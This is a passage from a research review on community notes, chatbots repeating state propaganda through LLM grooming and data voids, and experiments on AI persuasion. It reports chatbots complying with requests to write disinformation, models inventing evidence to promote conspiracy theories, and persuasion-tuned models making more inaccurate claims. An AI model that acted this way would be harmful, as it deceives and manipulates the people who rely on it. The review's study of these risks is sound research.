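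So far, AI writers seem to have added to human work more than they have replaced it. Among posts with a visible note in June 2026, 42% had only AI proposals and 30% had only human ones. Both kinds of writer still depend on professionals. Reuters was the source that Li and Bakker's writer cited most, and R Street found AFP Fact Check, Snopes and PolitiFact among the AI writers' regular sources. If Meta's withdrawal of funding leaves fact-checking organisations with fewer staff, note writers and the chatbots that draw on the same pages will have less to cite.

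### Where the programmes stand in late 2026

X relies entirely on notes and publishes its data and algorithm, which is why nearly all the research is about X. TikTok began showing a similar feature, Footnotes, to American users in July 2025, but kept its professional fact-checkers. In September 2026, Miller and colleagues still listed TikTok, along with YouTube, among the platforms with such a system.

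By September 2026, Meta's American programme had more than 1.4 million contributors and had published over 50,000 notes. Meta said that more than 200 million people in the United States saw a note in July, and that it now adds notes to twice as many posts a day as its fact-checkers used to label. Unlike a fact-check label, a note does not reduce a post's reach. Notes and fact-checks also cover different posts. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked up the posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that its programme was newer and needed time.

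Duplicate posts are probably part of the problem. In the European Union, where professional fact-checking continues, Meta applied fact-check labels to about 49 million pieces of content in 2025. Mündges, who coordinates a network of European fact-checkers and so has a stake in the matter, compares this with the 50,000 American notes. The comparison overstates the advantage of professional fact-checking, since software attached most of those labels to duplicates of a much smaller number of checked claims. Still, labelling duplicates automatically is a real advantage when hundreds of pages post the same invented story, because one fact-check can cover them all, while under the notes system each copy needs its own note and ratings.

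In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, without yet showing them to the public. Fact-checkers there continue to work during the test. In March the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, had warned in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that notes could be risky in repressive countries, during some elections and in conflicts. Meta accepted the Board's main recommendation only in part, promising to consider the criteria and keep the Board informed (*Community Notes PAO*, 2026). When the tests began, the Board urged Meta to keep professional fact-checking alongside the notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

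The Board also said Meta had promised to publish data "on par" with X's. By November the company offered only a page of notes from the previous 24 hours. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) draws on 6,519 notes collected from the data feed behind that page over the month before the midterms. About a quarter concerned American politics, and some corrected elected officials, whom the old programme had not fact-checked. Many others offered opinions or unnecessary context. The feed leaves out rejected notes and individual ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how many accurate notes Meta's raters blocked.

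## From 2025: chatbots and search summaries repeat false claims

Fact-check labels and community notes appear with public posts, but only the person who asked sees a chatbot's answer. Sadeghi (2025) points out in *AI and Data Voids* that there is no post to flag and no count of views, so researchers mostly have to ask the questions themselves. Sadeghi is an editor at NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news websites, catalogues false claims and sells this data to technology firms. NewsGuard has done most of the regular testing, and academic researchers have disputed its findings.

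It is hard to say how many people get news this way. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), reports that ChatGPT had close to 45 million users in the European Union in October 2025, about a tenth of the population. That total includes people who only want help with homework or recipes, so ChatGPT's audience for news is smaller. AI summaries, the machine-written answers above ordinary search results, also reach people who never open a chatbot.

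### Two routes into an answer

A false claim can reach a chatbot's answer through the model's training data or through a live web search. If many web pages in the training data repeat the claim, the model becomes more likely to produce it when someone asks about the subject. The answer then has no source attached, and until the developer retrains the model or replaces it, the claim stays there.

With live search, the chatbot turns the question into a search query, a search engine returns a list of pages, and software passes text from some of them to the model along with the question. The model bases its answer largely on that text and usually cites the pages. A page can affect answers within hours of going online, and it stops affecting them once the search engine drops it.

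Both routes are most vulnerable where there is a data void, a topic with so little reliable information online yet that false pages dominate the results. Sadeghi gives the example of Jepp Hansen. After Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih on 17 January 2025, Russian state media reported that the strike had killed a Danish F-16 pilot of that name who was training Ukrainian forces. The Danish military has no such instructor. The name had previously been associated only with an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America, so a search for the pilot found little except the invented story, and chatbots from Meta and You.com repeated it. But journalists had covered the massacre in Bucha in many languages, and when NewsGuard asked about it, every chatbot except China's DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity.

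A data void can arise because nobody has written about a subject. LLM grooming means deliberately publishing large amounts of propaganda so that language models learn or retrieve it. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, used the term in February 2025 for what it thought the Russian network Pravda was doing.

### The Pravda network

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, first identified the Pravda network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network has no connection with the older site Pravda.ru. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, in dozens of languages.

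The American Sunlight Project counted an average of 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or at least 3.6 million a year. DCWeekly, the site that switched to AI in 2023, had published about 650 a week. NewsGuard's co-chief executive later said the network published roughly 18,000 articles for each of its 207 false claims, according to NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025). That figure is probably much too high. It is close to a year's entire output divided by 207, which would mean that every article repeated one of the listed claims, but a network that copies state media wholesale must also publish many articles that don't.

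Hardly anyone reads these sites. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The American Sunlight Project inferred that the articles were meant for machines. John Mark Dougan, who runs the CopyCop sites, had described such a plan in Moscow in January 2025, saying that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But his speech is evidence of his own aims rather than TigerWeb's. Automated copying is also so cheap that a contractor might continue it even if it had no effect on anyone.

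There is less evidence about training than about search, because a chatbot that cites a Pravda page has evidently retrieved it. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, found that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as sources. This is a possible way into training data, because AI developers train on Wikipedia. A study in *Nature* provides more direct evidence that governments can affect what models learn. Models gave more favourable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English, and the study found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. Those governments control much of what appears in their own languages, which is a far greater advantage than the Pravda network's 150 little-read websites.

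### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard usually tests each false claim with three prompts: a neutral question about whether the claim is true, a request for details that assumes it is true, and a request from a "malign actor" for help spreading it. Analysts then classify each answer as a debunk, a non-response or a repetition of the claim.

The first large audit, in June 2024, covered 19 false stories from Dougan's network of imitation local newspapers. *Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) reports that ten chatbots received 57 prompts each, 570 in all. The chatbots repeated the false stories in 32% of their answers, 152 times without reservation and 29 times with a disclaimer. One said that the fake site ChicagoChron.com had "a reputation for accuracy". But nearly all the chatbots correctly rejected the story about Zelensky's yachts, which fact-checkers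 had already covered.

In March 2025 NewsGuard tested the same ten chatbots on 15 claims from the Pravda network, using 45 prompts per chatbot. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the claim (NewsGuard rounded this down to 33% in its headline), 48% debunked it and 18% were non-responses. Trump's social network, Truth Social, had never been available in Ukraine, but when NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots explained his supposed reasons.

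NewsGuard also regularly tested chatbots on false claims that were in the news. In August 2025 it tested ten chatbots on ten claims, again with three prompts per claim, as Euronews (2025) describes. They repeated 35% of the claims, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the increase to live web search, which led chatbots to answer questions they used to decline. Non-responses had fallen from 31% to zero.

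In that report, of every 100 answers in August 2024, 18 repeated the false claim, 31 were non-responses and 51 debunked the claim. A year later, 35 repeated it and 65 debunked it. Chatbots had therefore become more likely to give a false answer and also more likely to give a correct one, though the report's title mentions only one of these changes. Whether this is an improvement depends on what people do when a chatbot declines to answer. Someone who then finds a good news report is better off with one that declines, but someone who gives up or believes the rumour is not.

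Comparing two single months is also unreliable, because each round uses different claims. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) recorded failure rates of 40% in June 2025 and 25% in July, counting non-responses as failures. Chatbots did not improve that much in a month. The June claims included some about the war between Israel and Iran, about which false stories often spread before reporters could check them.

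Each chatbot's score is based on even fewer answers. For the August 2025 round, The Decoder reported error rates of 10% for Anthropic's Claude and about 17% for Google's Gemini, a difference of only two answers with 30 prompts each.

In January 2026, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims, and they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). In May it tested the same chatbots on ten claims, but its public summary of the May 2026 *Monitor* does not give the rate. The published rates from June 2024 to January 2026 range from 18% to 35%, with no clear trend.

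### The rebuttal

The strongest challenge to these figures came in October 2025 from *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, all of which could search the web. Five came from NewsGuard's March audit, and three concerned well-known propaganda themes, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. The other five were based on very specific claims found only on Pravda sites, for example that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The researchers asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers.

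Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and Gemini gave 14 of them. The chatbots linked to Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%). Of these, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's questions, 20 were responses to the very specific questions, and none were responses to questions on well-known themes. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids explained the links better than grooming did. They argued that if Pravda had influenced the models in general, its links should have appeared across all kinds of questions.

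The chatbots still handled the links poorly. Four of the 34 answers used Pravda to support a false claim. Of the other 30, only one explicitly called a Pravda site a source of disinformation, and about a third presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". A reader of those answers could reasonably conclude that the matter was unsettled.

### Why the rates differ

The two studies found links to Pravda at fairly similar rates. NewsGuard found them in 56 of 450 answers (12%), and Alyukov and colleagues found them in 8%. The studies differ far more in how often a chatbot endorsed the claim, and much of that difference probably comes from the questions they asked.

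A third of NewsGuard's prompts were direct requests for disinformation. One was to write the title and summary of a news article about a Ukrainian "troll factory" interfering in the American election, and eight out of ten chatbots did so. Propagandists could use the result, but this is a different failure from misleading an honest reader. If, for example, chatbots repeated a claim in response to 10% of neutral questions, 25% of leading questions and 65% of requests for disinformation, the average would be 33%, but someone who asked neutrally would receive a false answer only 10% of the time. Alyukov and colleagues made no requests for disinformation. They asked for "yes" or "no" followed by an explanation, and chatbots can reject a false premise more easily in that format than when a question begins with "why".

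The ISD study shows the effect of wording. Its 300 queries covered five subjects related to the war in Ukraine, in five languages and on four chatbots. Russian state-linked sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to slanted questions and 24% of answers to requests for evidence supporting a fixed opinion. Only two links in the study led to the Pravda network.

The scoring also differed, because NewsGuard counts a false claim as repeated even if the answer urges caution. Excluding those answers would lower its June 2024 rate from 32% to 27%, so the scoring difference explains only a small part of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues also complained that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts or its coding rules, which makes its audits difficult to replicate.

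Timing may also have mattered. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April 2025, nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its audit. By then, chatbots could find NewsGuard's own online explanation that Zelensky had not banned Truth Social, so the voids NewsGuard had tested in March may have been partly filled for those five questions.

Other studies used different measures. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank, concludes that major AI services cite propaganda in most of their answers about international conflicts. But an answer can cite a propaganda site to refute it. Researchers at the British think tank Demos took 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned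 outlet* that the five models they tested rejected or debunked the claims in 52% of answers. In 16.6%, the models endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. One model cited the group as evidence that Ukraine was processing human flesh for sale in shops. OpenAI replied that Demos had used a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral likewise said that the test used a raw model, not its finished product. The rates may therefore not apply to ordinary chatbot users, though people may encounter such models in other companies' apps.

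Together, the studies suggest that chatbots seldom repeat propaganda when asked a neutral question about a widely reported subject. The risk is higher when the subject is obscure, the claim is new or the question assumes the claim is true. People who have just read a false story are likely to ask that kind of question.

Alyukov and colleagues were less convincing when they treated data voids and grooming as rival explanations. They argued that Pravda republishes pro-Kremlin material of every kind and would concentrate on niche subjects if it were trying to exploit voids. But a network that translates everything will fill some voids without aiming at them, and a chatbot searching for those subjects can then find a Pravda page and nothing better. Their results are still evidence against the stronger claim that Russian propaganda has broadly infected the models.

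Language can also create voids. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, reported failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, counting non-responses as failures. The Times and a Nordic research group found in tests that chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. But in the ISD study, the choice between English, French, German, Italian and Spanish made little difference. This fits the void explanation, because all five languages have large news industries.

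### Chatbots compared with search engines

None of these tests shows whether people would have done better with an ordinary search. The American broadcaster NPR made this comparison with NewsGuard in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026. The experiment used 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. It included two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, but no malign requests. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv in June, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, so one question was why Ukraine had bombed it.

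NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude in mid-July and got 180 answers. NPR collected the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex, 120 pages in all, along with 62 AI summaries. NPR scored each answer on whether it opened by correcting the falsehood, accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that met all three criteria was classed as a debunk, one that met none as a complete failure, and any other as "muddled".

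The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and all six noticed the false premise about the monastery. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that the chatbots failed to challenge a story in 12 of the 180 answers (7%), which leaves roughly 30 muddled answers. The search engines failed on 18 of the 120 pages (15%).

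Both standards were lenient. A search page passed if one relevant link did not repeat the falsehood, even if all the others did, and a chatbot passed this comparison if any part of its answer met one of NPR's three tests. In one muddled answer, Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It added only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Someone who read only the beginning would have been misinformed, but so could someone who clicks only the first search result.

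The choice of search engines could also have affected the comparison. If ten of the 18 failures had come from Yandex, the other three engines would have failed on only 8 of 90 pages, or 9%, which is close to the chatbots' rate. Because the 30 questions came from only 15 stories, a few difficult stories could also shift all the results. The experiment is good evidence that chatbots with web access are no worse than search engines for this purpose, but weaker evidence that they are twice as good.

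AI summaries did worse than either. They usually debunked the stories, but left them unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries appeared for all but three of the questions and answered most of them correctly. Microsoft's Bing showed summaries for fewer than half of the questions, and most of those summaries failed to debunk the story. DuckDuckGo's results fell in between. Google does not let people opt out of its summaries, so even a low failure rate would affect people who only wanted a list of links.

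Google objected that many of the supposed failures contained useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. The objection about rarity is partly right, because the results cannot show how often ordinary users see propaganda, and nobody outside the companies has the data to find out. But rarity does not explain why summaries did worse than chatbots on the same questions, and a rare question can become common within hours if a false story spreads. The objection about context is weaker, since people read summaries largely to avoid opening the links.

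Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the pages cited in Google's search summaries did not support about one in nine of the summaries' factual claims. Most of those claims simply had no citation, but a small fraction were fabricated.

### Remedies inside chatbots

The simplest remedy is to stop chatbots from retrieving known propaganda sites. ISD recommended that companies build a shared list of state-linked sources and either block them or label them clearly. This would help with the sites on the list, but Pravda keeps adding new domains, and other sites carry the same stories. In the ISD study, ChatGPT cited an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated its claims, using other unreliable sources.

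Companies can also give the model a fact-check to read before it answers. In December 2025 NewsGuard described a system that blocked unreliable publishers, compared each question with a database of known false claims, and passed NewsGuard's correction to the model if it found a match. On 30 prompts about Russian false claims, the leading chatbots repeated the claim 20% of the time, and the protected model never did. NewsGuard sells both datasets it was testing, and Microsoft already licenses its data for Copilot. The test showed that looking up known false claims works, which is unsurprising because the prompts were about the kind of claim the database exists to cover. It did not test claims that nobody has checked yet. Even for known claims, zero failures in 30 attempts is consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 10%.

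When a story has not been fact-checked, a chatbot could warn that it has found few reliable sources. Some search engines already show banners on such queries, though inconsistently, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest passing these warnings on to chatbots. The software would first have to detect that sources are thin. A hundred Pravda sites carrying the same translated article might look like ample coverage unless the software identified them as copies. A company can also withhold the answer. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions on which Bing had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. This prevents a false summary but leaves the reader with the ordinary links, which may be no more accurate.

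Publishing reliable pages that any chatbot can find may be the most durable remedy. Morgan Wack, who also studied DCWeekly, and other researchers examined how models handle false stories with little credible coverage. As Abu-Fadel reports, the models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of the others. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which other journalists are also more likely to cover, so the fact-checks may not have caused the whole difference. An exploratory analysis suggested that corrections can improve later answers once they enter a model's training data. If so, a fact-check can keep improving answers long after the post it corrected has disappeared, including in chatbots whose makers never paid for it. But corrections cannot help in the first hours of a crisis, before anyone has written them.

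## 2025: how far AI-written arguments and conversations persuade

Experiments up to 2024 gave little evidence that AI was unusually persuasive. In 2023 Huang and Wang pooled the early studies and found that AI was, on average, no more persuasive than human communicators. Many tests, like the survey of DCWeekly's articles, used single texts that people read without replying.

Researchers disagreed about whether tailoring a message to its reader made it more persuasive. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their own ideology. But *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out that readers can admire a message without changing their minds. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither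 customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Tailoring works only if people respond differently to the same argument, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that earlier research had disputed that they do.

### What makes a conversation persuasive

Two papers published on 4 December 2025 tested conversations on a much larger scale. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Averaged across versions of the AI, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points. That average could mean that nearly everyone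 moved slightly without changing sides, or that one person in five moved by 47 points.

Conversations persuaded people more than a single message did. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shifted readers' views by 6.9 points, while a conversation with the same model shifted them by 10.5. A month after talking to another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift.

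Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the models and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive:

| Change | Added shift (points) | Shift without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Picking the most promising of several replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
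| Picking the most promising of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the gap between them came from the later stages of training. The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn, this model scored at least 12 possible replies, and the chatbot sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Llama from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. A propagandist with a private copy of Llama could use the same method, although training the second model would take thousands of recorded conversations.

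Personalisation added less than one point whichever method the researchers used, even when the model knew the participant's opinion and the reasons for it. This supports Simon, Altay and Mercier's 2023 argument that tailoring brings little consistent benefit. Plain information was also more persuasive than psychological techniques. Models that appealed to the participant's moral values did worse than models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

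### More claims, less accuracy

The instruction to supply evidence seems to have worked by increasing the number of factual claims. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the claims also became less accurate. An automated fact-checker, which agreed closely with professionals, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when it was told to supply facts.

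The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted people's views by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among those who were initially opposed. It made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average version made 5.6, 16% of them inaccurate. That works out to about seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average version.

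The inaccurate claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large version of Llama to invent evidence, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more convincing. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both December papers, told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to keep producing evidence may run out of well-established facts. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy is not inevitable, since training Llama to imitate successful conversations made its claims more accurate without making it less persuasive.

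### Conversations about candidates

The other December paper, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues in *Nature*, tested whether conversations with a model change support for candidates. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The conversations moved support by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect was largest among people who had opposed the candidate, and it was larger when the conversations dealt with policy than with personality.

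In a US experiment with AI chatbots, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). In similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to ten points. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that roughly one in ten respondents in those two countries, and one in 25 in the United States, said their voting intention had changed. The US effect may have been smaller because most Americans already knew a great deal about Trump and Harris. In Massachusetts, a test on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs produced effects of more than ten points.

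Vargiu and Nai compare these shifts with political advertising, which they estimate changes less than one vote in a hundred. The comparison makes the chatbots look more effective than has been shown, because a shift of a few points on a preference scale, measured minutes after a conversation, may not change anyone's vote.

The models had instructions to stay factual, and most of their claims were accurate. But in all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models may contain more information useful to one side than to the other.

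### Learning from a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

These results seem to conflict with an experiment in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a paper by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In trials, 2,858 people researched subjects such as immigration and vaccines with either a chatbot or a search engine. Their belief in true statements rose, and their belief in false ones fell, almost exactly as much with the chatbot as with the search engine, even when the chatbot had instructions to be more persuasive. The paper also reports that 13% of eligible voters used chatbots for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election.

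Both findings can be right, because most of what the chatbots produced was true. If a conversation contains ten claims and eight are accurate, a person who believes them all learns eight truths and two falsehoods. The trials also tested whether people could recognise particular statements as true or false, and someone could do well on that test after reading only the facts that favour one policy. Immigration and vaccines are also well documented, so the trials provide little evidence about the obscure or breaking stories that chatbots had trouble with in NewsGuard's audits.

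### Chatbots against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), a team that included several of the same researchers, compared AI with 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, received pay for about eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were writing to a person or a machine. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more.

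Most of the AI's advantage came from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. The researchers let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them, but the gap narrowed only slightly. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The test was somewhat hard on the debaters because, unlike real campaign workers, they could not paste in prepared text.

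Participants were also poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether participants thought their partner had "lied or made things up". Fact-checking by the audience is therefore a weak safeguard, at least during a fast conversation.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. A campaign that wanted to change an election result this way would have to reach voters shortly before the vote or talk to them repeatedly, and no one has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

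### Using the method against conspiracy theories

A chatbot that can quickly find relevant facts may also be able to correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and a model argued against their reasons. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted for at least two months. Ordinary corrections of conspiracy theories usually have modest effects, and often have even smaller effects or none among committed believers.

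In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans to find the cause. In the second, participants' average confidence in their theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9 out of 100 after a conversation about it. Confidence changed by 1.4 points in a control group that discussed unrelated topics such as cats and dogs. Of the participants who had leaned towards believing their theory, 23% ended up leaning against it, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

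The first experiment removed possible causes one at a time. The standard conversation lowered confidence by 10.9 points. This effect did not detectably change when the researchers told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate or halved the length of the replies. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so these changes may have weakened the effect by less than that. But when the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, confidence fell by only 3.8 points. In the second experiment, a single message that answered the participant's reasons kept about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation. This makes the method easier to use, since people only have to explain a belief and read one reply.

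The effect also appeared in other experiments, though its size varied. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found a reduction of ten points for conspiracy theories and five for other beliefs that experts reject, such as pseudoscience. Describing the chatbot as an expert instead of an AI made no significant difference. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) tested theories about COVID-19. Confidence in the theories fell by seven points when participants knew they were talking to an AI, and by nearly twice as much when they thought they were talking to a person. They also saw the supposed person as more neutral. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may have become warier of chatbots, especially on health. A health service could hardly use this difference, because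 it would have to lie to patients about who was advising them.

### When AI fact-checks do not help

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's assessments of true and false political headlines. ChatGPT identified about 90% of the false headlines, but on average its assessments did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by humans did. People became less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had wrongly called false, and more likely to believe false ones about which it was unsure.

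The model was older than those in the later conspiracy experiments, and it assessed headlines without responding to each person's reasons for believing or doubting them. The two kinds of experiment also measure success differently. Conspiracy experiments usually measure whether confidence in one belief falls, and nearly all of those beliefs are false. A chatbot that made people doubt everything would do well on that measure, but it would not improve discernment, because people would also stop believing true headlines.

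### Using the method to spread conspiracy theories

The same technique can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told a model to argue for or against it. The standard version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered belief by 12.9 points when arguing against it. It complied with 97% of the instructions to promote a theory. A version without safeguards had similar effects, so the safeguards evidently did little to prevent this use.

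Participants rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger and more informative, and were more willing to trust AI afterwards. But when a second conversation immediately corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. That is encouraging, though people targeted by real propaganda might not get such a correction.

Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the promotional effect by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points, but had little effect on debunking. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not try to promote the theory and often argued against it. It remained somewhat persuasive because true facts can mislead when they are carefully selected or lack context, even if a fact-checker who examined each claim separately could find nothing wrong.

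The researchers then tested four leading models with their normal safeguards in place and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was instructed to promote the theory but usually refused or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build a capable model that resists such instructions, but a propagandist can use a model that does not.

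People were more cautious about what they would post. After debunking conversations, the share willing to publish a post supporting their theory fell by about 24 percentage points. None of the four models raised that share by a statistically significant amount when told to promote the theory. The posts were mock ones, because asking people to publish falsehoods would have been unethical, but the results suggest that a private change of belief does not automatically spread to others.

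### From paid participants to voters

All these people had agreed to take part in a study, and most were paid. In the *Science* experiments, they needed only two exchanges to be paid but averaged seven, which suggests that many found the discussion interesting. Still, they had already set aside time for a survey. Nobody knows how many people would hold long political discussions with a chatbot in ordinary life, and the 2025 preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* calls this a critical bottleneck.

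A persuasive conversation can shift overall opinion less than a weaker advertisement if it reaches far fewer people. If 1% of voters finish a conversation that moves them by ten points, and 60% see an advertisement that moves them by half a point, the conversations shift average opinion among all voters by 0.1 points and the advertisement by 0.3. Opponents would also send their own messages, which the main experiments did not include.

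People discuss politics with chatbots mostly for practical purposes. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seeking information, writing and processing documents accounted for 89.5% of users' political messages. This kind of use resembles the UK institute's trials more than a debate with a persuader. It would protect people less if a company or government secretly told a popular assistant to favour one side, because users could encounter the bias without seeking out an argument.

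Campaigns can also start conversations with voters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI for two-way text conversations. Voters may ignore these messages, as most users ignored the fake accounts described in OpenAI's reports.

Knowing that a chatbot is trying to persuade them does not reliably protect people. Participants in the *Nature* experiments knew this, according to Nature Asia, and still changed their views. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a fuller warning on 3,208 people. The warning explained that developers and users can prompt models to manipulate, and that the answers may be inaccurate or one-sided. The result supports such warnings. *Just the Facts* found no detectable benefit from disclosing only the AI's aim, but its test could have missed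 a modest benefit.

Changes in opinion also poorly predict changes in behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), chatbots persuaded people to sign real petitions and give money to charity, but their effects on attitudes did not correlate with their effects on actions. Supplying information was the best way to change opinions but had no clear advantage in changing behaviour. In another experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues let people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. None of these experiments observed voting, which is a different decision.

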